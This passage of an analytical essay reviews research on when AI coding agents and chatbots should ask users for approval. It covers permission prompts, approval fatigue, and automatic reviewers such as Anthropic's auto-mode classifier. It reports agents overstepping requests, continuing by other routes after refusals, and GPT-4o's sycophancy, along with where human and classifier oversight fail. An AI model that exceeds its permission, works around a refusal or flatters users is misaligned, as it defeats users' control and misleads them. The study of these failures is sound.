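Raters usually judge requests by a standard the developer chose in advance. Turan's guard for coding agents, for example, scored the risk of each action and referred high-scoring ones to a person. This works if risk is what makes users want a say. If they also want to be asked for other reasons, such a guard will interrupt them at the wrong moments even if its risk scores are perfect.

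Surveys and interviews can show which considerations matter and to whom, but not what the taxpayer would approve with a real return to file, because participants mostly answer in general terms and face no consequences. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers how far AI should go in their own work. *Let the Agent Do It?* combines interviews and a survey about coding agents' permission requests. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked about imagined tasks in daily life and work. Of these four studies, only *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) had people use a working agent.

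| Study | Who took part | A main result |
|---|---|---|
| Choudhuri and colleagues | 448 developers at Microsoft | 26% of answers let AI act without required approval |
| *Let the Agent Do It?* | 18 software practitioners interviewed, 115 surveyed (107 on permissions) | 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data |
| Pochampally and colleagues | 20 computer science students | Wish for approval averaged 4.65 out of 5 for sending an email and 2.40 for a file check |
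| Wheeler and colleagues | 289 US adults who had used AI | For 15.0% of tasks people wanted AI to do everything, and for 16.0% nothing |

### Work that people want to keep

Choudhuri and colleagues had developers rate tasks such as fixing bugs or mentoring by how valuable the task was, how much they identified with and enjoyed it, how accountable they felt for the result, and how much effort it took. The developers then wrote where they wanted AI to play the biggest role and what they didn't want it to handle.

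Three language models sorted these answers into five levels. At level 1, AI has no part in the task. At level 2 it makes suggestions, and at level 3 it does the work but the developer must approve the result. At level 4 it goes ahead unless the developer objects, and at level 5 it acts alone. The models placed 74% of answers at levels 1 to 3, where AI cannot go ahead without the developer's approval.

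Choudhuri and colleagues analyzed 1,476 answers about particular tasks and found that, of the four ratings, only identification with the task predicted the overall level of autonomy that developers accepted. Developers accepted less autonomy for tasks they identified with, and more if they had more experience with AI or a higher tolerance for risk.

These effects are modest. In Choudhuri and colleagues' analysis of the line between levels 3 and 4 alone, a one-standard-deviation increase in identification multiplied the odds of crossing it by 0.85, which would lower the overall share from 26% to about 23%. The same increase in AI experience would raise the share to about 31%, and in risk tolerance to about 33%. The type of work mattered more. The odds of accepting a higher level were only a third as high for mentoring, communication and similar work as for software development.

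Developers who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI go from suggesting work to producing it, the one point on the scale where accountability mattered. One developer wrote of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it". Heavy demands seemed to make developers more willing to give up the final say, but this finding may not hold up, because demands had no significant effect in another model of the same boundary or in the overall pattern.

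Ratings, traits and types of work together explained only 7% of the variation in answers. Adding each developer's general tendency to accept more or less autonomy raised this to 49%. A developer's answers about other tasks therefore contain information that the measured traits did not capture. Some of this consistency may come from the method, though, because developers often described several tasks in one reply, and one general sentence could affect the autonomy level for all of them.

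The levels are also uncertain. One developer's answer received level 5 for saying that they had used AI from the first idea to the finished product, which describes how they work more than what they authorise AI to do. In another answer, rated level 2, the same developer kept final judgement calls away from AI. Two researchers who recoded a sample agreed closely with the models, but even careful coding can't recover what people didn't say about approval.

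### If outside raters score only risk

Choudhuri and colleagues' results suggest that a risk score leaves out reasons that matter to users. They don't show that risk is unimportant, because the researchers didn't ask how risky each task was. Some developers wanted AI not to lead planning, because a mistake could derail a whole project.

Developers often kept mentoring entirely for themselves but accepted high levels of autonomy for security scans. Suppose outsiders rate mentoring a new colleague as low risk and a security scan as high risk. A gate based on those scores would let the agent answer the colleague's questions but make it stop before the scan, which is the reverse of what many developers would want.

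In the formula for the cut-off, a risk score helps estimate L, the loss from an unwanted action, but it doesn't measure p, the probability that the user approves. It may also underestimate L. If someone enjoys a task or learns from it, she loses something when an agent does it for her, even if the agent makes no mistakes.

Asking raters how much people identify with each task would help only a little. Raters could probably guess that people care more about mentoring than about setting up a test environment, but they couldn't guess how a particular person feels. Even knowing that might not be enough to tell what the person wants AI to do. Two developers in the survey wrote that they enjoy or love coding, but one wanted AI only to make suggestions, while the other was ready to hand the work over because there was too much of it.

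Outsiders can judge whether an action is reversible, who will see it and whether it fits the user's instructions. But only the user knows whether she would rather do the task herself, whether she will have to answer for the result, and how busy she is.

### Actions that can't be undone

The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. They worked with invented documents and a test email account, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

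| Task | Stakes assigned by the researchers | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

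Users most wanted to be asked to approve the email and least wanted to be asked about the assignment, even though the assignment had the highest stakes. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the email stood out because the agent couldn't take it back and another person would see it.

The comparison supports a narrower conclusion. In the assignment task, the agent identified the right file but didn't submit it, so the students were comparing an agent that acted with one that gave advice. They also did the tasks in a fixed order, and the email received the lowest rating for success, so part of their wish to be asked for approval may reflect a less satisfactory result. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of visibility to others.

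All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, although the task was to have it draft *and send* one. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. A rater could have correctly predicted that this student wanted the email sent, but a gate based on that prediction would have let the agent send it without the review the student also wanted.

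Some students wanted to know about harmless actions too. In the planning task, eight were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder. They might not have wanted the agent to ask first, but they would have liked it to mention what it had done.

### How the question changes the answer

The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* had similar concerns about actions they couldn't reverse. In the survey, 69.2% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. Almost as many respondents (67.3%) were less likely to grant a request that didn't match what they had asked for.

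Permission to use a resource doesn't determine what the agent may do with it. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Raters who approve "write access to the workspace" would miss this problem, because the agent exceeded the request while staying within its permissions.

Practitioners were most opposed to sharing sensitive data, with 61.7% saying they would never give an agent access to it and 58.9% saying the same of email or other personal information. Wu and colleagues' participants were much more permissive, and only 18.0% of their answers about the data the tax tool needed were "never". The two groups are different, and a coding agent seldom needs personal data. But the practitioners were also judging a broad category without a specific task in mind, which encourages people to state a general principle.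 If a developer turned those principles into fixed rules, the agent might block transfers that the same people would allow for a specific task.

In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, privacy seemed not to matter. Each person said how much of nine tasks, one from each area of life, they would want an AI system to do. People wanted the most automation for travel and communication, and the least for mental health and emotional support. In personal finance, which is closest to the taxpayer's case, people gave the AI the entire task in 17.0% of answers and none of it in 18.7%.

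Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. People who trusted it one point more on a five-point scale wanted about half a point more automation. Those who worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less. Concern about privacy made no difference once Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for the other factors.

People may still care about privacy. Someone who worries about her data may trust the agent less as a result, and comparing people with equal trust would hide this effect. Wheeler and colleagues also asked how much of the task the AI should do, not whether it should ask first. The taxpayer could want an agent to prepare her entire return but still want it to get her approval before sending her number.

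The two large surveys also seem to disagree about identity, which predicted the answers of Choudhuri and colleagues' developers but not those of Wheeler and colleagues' participants. This is at least partly because the surveys asked different questions. Choudhuri and colleagues asked whether people identified with the work and enjoyed it, while Wheeler and colleagues asked whether its *results* affected people's long-term well-being or identity. Wheeler and colleagues also asked about fulfilment, which is closer to what the developers rated, and found an effect in the same direction.

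Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say. Participants' written answers only partly support this. Among people who wanted at least some automation, 48.0% of answers asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result, and only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or choose. The question didn't mention approval, so 8.8% is probably too low. Students in Pochampally and colleagues' study rated their preference for approving important actions at 4.60 out of 5, but they had just watched an agent send an email without a preview. People may not think to ask for an approval step until they have seen an agent act without one.

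### When to check a long task

A user who wants to keep control may still not want a prompt at every step. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise existing agents and found that they usually dealt with mistakes in the same way:

1. The user looks at the result and decides whether it is right.
2. If it is wrong, she goes back through the steps to find the first mistake.
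3. She tells the agent how to correct it.
4. The agent redoes that step and the ones after it.

Zhou and colleagues used this pattern to build a model for deciding when to ask for a check. Its inputs are the time each part takes and the probability that the agent gets each step right. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that minimise the expected total time. After a successful check, the user only has to search later steps for mistakes.

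Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 3 of a ten-step task, and that checking the result, inspecting one step and redoing one step each take a minute. If the user checks only at the end, she spends one minute noticing the problem, three finding it, eight waiting for the agent to redo steps 3 to 10 and one checking again, for a total of 13. If she also checks after step 5, the agent has to redo only steps 3 to 5 before continuing, and the total falls to nine minutes. Explaining the correction takes the same time in both cases.

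The extra check saves four minutes if there is one mistake and wastes one minute if there is none. If we ignore the possibility of several mistakes, the check is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 20%. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will make at least one mistake in about 40% of ten-step tasks, so the user should check halfway. At 98% per step, the chance is about 18%, and she should wait until the end.

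Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people in simulations of online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the model's schedule reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 39 participants (81%) preferred it. Checking at the end was the only alternative tested, so the results don't show whether the model's timing is better than checking at regular intervals.

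The model also assumes that each result is clearly right or wrong. But when Zhou and colleagues watched people use existing agents, one agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and participants struggled to decide whether that was a mistake. Benchmarks can provide an agent's error rate on well-defined steps, but the right hotel depends on what the traveller wants.

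The model also doesn't account for harm the agent can't reverse. It minimises time and assumes the agent can redo a faulty step. If checking after every third step were fastest, the model might schedule a check just after the agent had sent the taxpayer's social security number. An agent would still need a separate approval step before irreversible actions.

### Stated wishes and actual approvals

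People don't always pay as much attention to requests as they say they want to. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. About a third (33.6%) said they skimmed them, and the same share had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, they would ship the code without reading any of it, as long as it worked.

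Asking users for approval may not protect them. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When participants could write rules in advance, they set most of the rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent made a request. This arrangement blocked less overreach than approving every action individually or having a model review the actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

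Users' stated rules may have expressed what they wanted while their approvals were careless, or the details of a request may have changed their minds. To tell which, researchers would have to follow the same person from stating a rule to making a real decision, then ask about that decision. The same uncertainty affects systems that learn from past approvals.

Current products give users few ways to express more detailed wishes. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and compared five commercial agents. They found that the commercial agents often gave users limited control, making them choose between tiresome manual approvals and automatic decisions by a language model. Manual approval applies a user's wishes to one action at a time, possibly when she is tired. Automatic approval reflects her wishes only as far as the model has information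 about them and uses it correctly.

Some practitioners work around this by setting their own limits. Of those surveyed, 50.5% constrained agents in advance, for example by closing off directories or commands, and 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources. Such limits suit a developer who wants to protect certain files, but they work less well for one who wants to write the interesting parts of a program herself, because she can't specify those parts with a list of directories.

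Even an explicit refusal can be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which eventually stopped asking and continued the job another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. If the taxpayer won't let an agent send her number to one tax tool, she may distrust that company or not want to file online at all. Trying a different tool would help her in the first case but go against her wishes in the second.

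## What records of systems in use show

Companies that run AI agents and chatbots record what users decide about their own files and conversations. These decisions are first-party labels from real tasks, so no one had to imagine a task or guess what a stranger would want. If users' clicks reliably showed what they wanted, a developer could estimate p, the probability that a user approves, from these records, without outside raters.

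### Approving almost everything

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of these prompts. It had reported 93% in an earlier engineering post on auto mode, where a classifier handles the approvals instead. If both figures measure the same thing, refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may propose fewer commands that users would refuse.

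Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. The rate can't show that by itself, because attentive users would also approve 97% of requests if they objected to only 3%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the paper's illustration of its use inside OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review, and the reviewer, which doesn't tire, approved 713 of them (99%).

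Users reject 39% of plans, and Anthropic concludes from this that people look harder at plans than at single requests. That is plausible, but a plan also contains more to object to. Someone who objected to 3% of steps, and rejected any plan containing such a step, would reject 39% of 16-step plans. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for a change to it.

Standing rules look like better evidence, because someone has to decide to write one. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule, which lets matching shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules seem to be very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.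 Almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one if those are percentages of all users, or about half did if they are percentages of rule-writers.

Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allow every command beginning with "python", so lack of expertise doesn't fully explain why people write such broad rules. A developer who writes one may only want to stop the prompts about running tests. Anthropic's auto mode sets the broadest rules aside while it is on, so Anthropic in effect treats them as mistakes, even though users wrote them deliberately. A user who really wants no checks has to switch to another mode.

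The log also leaves out many decisions. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Approval rates also don't show how often users step in on their own. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use, quoted in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports from the same study that experienced users interrupt the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Some people evidently stop reviewing each step but keep watching. An interruption may be a better record of an objection than a click on a prompt, because the user has to notice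 the problem without being asked.

### One dangerous command

To find out whether people read the permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They did coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. The auto mode classifier judged the same commands.

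The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. Anthropic gives enough detail to reconstruct how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%, because they refused just 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

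Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

Fatigue also can't be the main problem, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer made no errors on the first 25 requests. Showing people fewer prompts might keep their catch rate near 17%, which is still very low.

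### What the testers were standing in for

The testers were stand-ins for developers. They had no work of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than real developers, though knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. To match the classifier, real developers would have to be about six and a half times as likely as the testers to catch a dangerous command, so the classifier probably does catch more than developers would, even if the size of the gap is wrong.

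The vendor ran the study, which makes the recorded answers somewhat independent of Anthropic. But Anthropic provided the definition of a dangerous command, and it published the result to support making auto mode the default. It also didn't report how often testers or the classifier in this study stopped harmless commands. That matters because a reviewer that refused every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones. Other data suggest that the classifier doesn't do this, since an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions the agent took inside Anthropic.

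The study also measured whether people detect danger, not whether an approval matches their wishes. The two nearly always coincide for a clearly dangerous command, because hardly anyone wants to lose their files, but they may differ in the case of the taxpayer's social security number.

But if real users miss unwanted requests as often as testers missed dangerous ones, they notice only 13.6% of the requests they would refuse on reflection, and a refusal rate of 3% implies that 22% of requests are unwanted (0.03 / 0.136). If they notice only 5%, the figure is 60%. The same log could come from users who want anywhere from 40% to 97% of what the agent proposes. Without an independent measure of attention, we can learn very little about p from approval rates.

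Such inattention would lower the cut-off much further than in the earlier example of a tired user. With L = 10 and A = 1, the testers' early catch rate of 17% brings it down to 0.41. At a catch rate of 5%, asking is never worthwhile, because even when every request is unwanted it prevents an average loss of only 0.5, which is less than the loss of 1 from interrupting the user. Because a routine prompt gives the taxpayer very little protection, the developer should block the action or ask in a way she is likely to read. The lower cut-off is not a reason for an agent to send her number when 41% of people would approve.

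OpenAI's evaluation shows how the same weakness can affect a test of a reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found that their automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. They also say that tired users approve commands without understanding them, so some of those approvals may have been mistakes that the reviewer should have caught. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The researchers use the figure to measure how rarely the reviewer blocks requests that users approve, which is reasonable, and they test safety separately on synthetic cases.

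### Danger and consent

Anthropic's classifier seems better at recognising danger than at judging what a user has agreed to. The company's earlier post describes testing it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. Employees had refused some of these at the time, and others were discovered afterwards. The classifier let through about nine of the 52, or 17%. In a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

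In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Or the user might have approved a similar action earlier, but only for that one time. This is a perspective gap, although the outsider is a program, because the classifier has to infer from the user's words how much she meant to allow.

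The classifier's decisions matched users' wishes less closely when the team hid the users' messages and showed it only the agent's actions. It missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic writes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

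These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions each mode had in total. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 63 contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. Users also choose their mode, and people who work on fragile systems may be more likely to keep manual approval.

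The second scale is also a problem, because a model decided what each user had asked for. If it mistakes vague instructions for consent, as the classifier does, it will count as requested the same harmful actions that auto mode wrongly allows, and auto mode will look safer than it is. In the manual sessions, users or their own rules had presumably approved the harmful actions, yet the grader counted them as unwanted. The grader is probably right in most cases where a database was deleted, but Anthropic could have asked the users whether they wanted these actions.

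### When people like what they get

Ratings of chatbot answers can mislead even when people give them carefully. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

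OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, the company said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy.

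Its checks before release mostly looked good, though none specifically tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, but the trial relied on ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. A bias towards agreeable answers could raise the score in this trial as well as in training, much as the labelers who judged InstructGPT could have missed misreadings they shared with the labelers who helped train it.

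The warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, experienced staff who talk with each new model before its release. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive results from users over these impressions. It later called this the wrong decision and began a full rollback on 28 April.

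More ratings of the same kind wouldn't have helped, since errors that lean in one direction don't cancel out. But users weren't simply worse judges than the testers. OpenAI also monitored user feedback in the two days after the release, when it concluded that something was wrong. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more to long-term satisfaction. The same person may like a flattering answer today but dislike getting them for a month. The case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI made several changes in the same update and published no comparison with the ratings signal removed.

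Conversations with Claude show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million of them for signs that the chatbot risked distorting people's beliefs or value judgements, or leading them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, occurring in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations. According to The Decoder, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than average, but they received fewer than average when there were signs that people had acted on what the chatbot told them. People may rate such advice differently once they have experienced the results.

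### Telling careful users from careless ones

Chatbots sometimes show a user two answers to her own question and ask which she prefers. She knows what she wanted, but she isn't paid to read both answers and may choose carelessly. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend detecting careless paid raters by repeating questions, but developers can't easily do this with users, who bring their own questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. A user who chooses carefully should pick the stronger model's answer more often than one who clicks at random.

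Let m be the share of comparisons that the stronger model wins among people in general, and let h be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin tosses to 1 for full care. Then:

probability of picking the stronger model = 1/2 + h × (m − 1/2)

If the stronger model wins 74% of comparisons, a fully careful user picks it 74% of the time, a user who chooses at random picks it 50% of the time, and a user halfway between them picks it 62% of the time. The method alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across all users, until the estimates stabilize. The developer then trains only on choices from the most attentive users.

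One user's choices give only a rough estimate of her attentiveness. With 50 comparisons, chance alone typically moves a user's share by six or seven percentage points, which shifts the estimate by more than a quarter of the scale in this example. A much wider gap in quality between the two answers makes careful users easier to identify, but Cai and Li cite evidence that too wide a gap can make the training worse.

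m also can't be worked out from the clicks. If every user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, they could all be careful users judging a model that gives the better answer 60% of the time, or mostly careless users judging one that always does. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons to settle this. Outsiders' judgements would then help decide which users count as careful about their own questions.

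In their tests, training on the most attentive 80% of users worked better than training on everyone. The new model's win rate against the original rose from 63% to 67% in one case and from 67% to 68% in another. But the users were simulated. Their careful choices came from a reward model and their careless ones from a coin toss, so they all had the same preferences, and any departure from those could only be carelessness.

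Real users differ in which answers they prefer. Suppose a user likes short answers, and the weaker model tends to write them. If she picks each model half the time, the method will rate her 0, as if she were choosing at random, however carefully she reads. A user who picks the weaker model 80% of the time clearly isn't choosing at random, but she would also get a 0 because the scale goes no lower. Like the filter that removed permissive raters from PluriHarms, this one can remove disagreement along with noise. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by topic, which would help with different kinds of questions but not with different tastes in answers to the same question.

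### Agreement that sounds like support

Readers may find some features of an answer hard to notice without training. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 respond to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. It answered each post once by default, once in the role of a close friend and once in the role of a therapist. One measure was *endorsement*, which mainly meant accepting the poster's account of what caused the problem or agreeing with their moral judgement of other people. Responses in both roles were more soothing than the default, but the friend responses contained more endorsement than the default and the therapist responses contained less.

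The team then recruited 94 US adults on Prolific and gave them a simplified version of the scoring guide. By majority vote, these raters identified 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both marked. With so few instances, the true figure could be from 42% to 75%. The Prolific raters also rated the friend and the therapist almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

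Chi and colleagues call this a blind spot in evaluation by preference. But the Prolific participants were strangers to the posters, so the study doesn't show what users would notice. People who had asked for help might be even less likely to notice agreement, because they already believe their own account. They might also object when a chatbot gets the story wrong. The equal ratings are also weak evidence of a blind spot. The friend accepted the poster's account only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did, so overall ratings could be similar even if participants noticed every instance. Comparing ratings of responses with and without endorsement would test this more directly.

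The clinical standard has limits too. The two trained annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement (kappa 0.40). A chatbot also isn't always wrong to side with a user, since some people who complain of unfair treatment have been treated unfairly. A trained outsider can notice that the chatbot accepted one side of a story but can't tell from the post whether that side is true.

### Votes are not preferences either

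Public votes come from much larger crowds. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and ranked each answer by its votes relative to other answers to the same question. They also asked language models to write answers aimed at different levels of popularity. For the highest levels, the models added more claims, evidence and explicit reasoning. Among the real answers, the more popular ones tended to have more emotional appeal and memorable expression, but slightly less explicit reasoning.

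Language models were also poor at picking out the popular answers. Across four models, the average correlation between their rankings and readers' votes ranged from −0.13 to 0.18, so a developer who used one of them as a stand-in for readers would learn little about what readers vote for.

That doesn't make votes the right standard. The study treats them as signals of engagement rather than measures of preference, because they also depend on how many people see an answer and when. Most voters are readers rather than the person who asked the question, so they are outsiders too. In a separate test, 100 annotators compared real answers with ones that models had written directly and said which they would be more likely to like or endorse. They chose the model's answer in 60.4% of pairs, although they judged the real one more human in 93.3%. Side-by-side choices apparently differ from the votes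 answers collect on a website, and neither shows which answer helped the asker.

### Which errors an outsider can correct

An outsider can correct a user's mistake when the evidence is in the action or the text itself. A command that wipes a database is dangerous no matter who asked for it, so a classifier can stop it without knowing anything about the developer. A reviewer can warn that a rule meant for running tests also covers deleting files, and a trained reader can mark where a chatbot merely agreed with someone. The user may have missed these facts, and she can still decide what to do once she knows them.

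An outsider can't correct an error that depends on what the user meant, what she likes or how she will feel later. Anthropic's classifier wrongly treated vague instructions as consent, and Cai and Li's method would treat unusual taste as carelessness. In these cases the developer needs more evidence from the user, such as an answer to a direct question or a rating after she has seen the consequences.

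A user's refusal is more likely to be deliberate than her approval, because she can click "yes" without thinking by her fiftieth prompt, whereas refusing holds up her own work. An outsider's warning is therefore a good reason to question her approval, but not to override her refusal. Auto mode already applies this caution about approvals to data leaks. Its classifier is meant never to approve sending code or secrets outside, and a user who wants to do so must run the command herself or leave auto mode.
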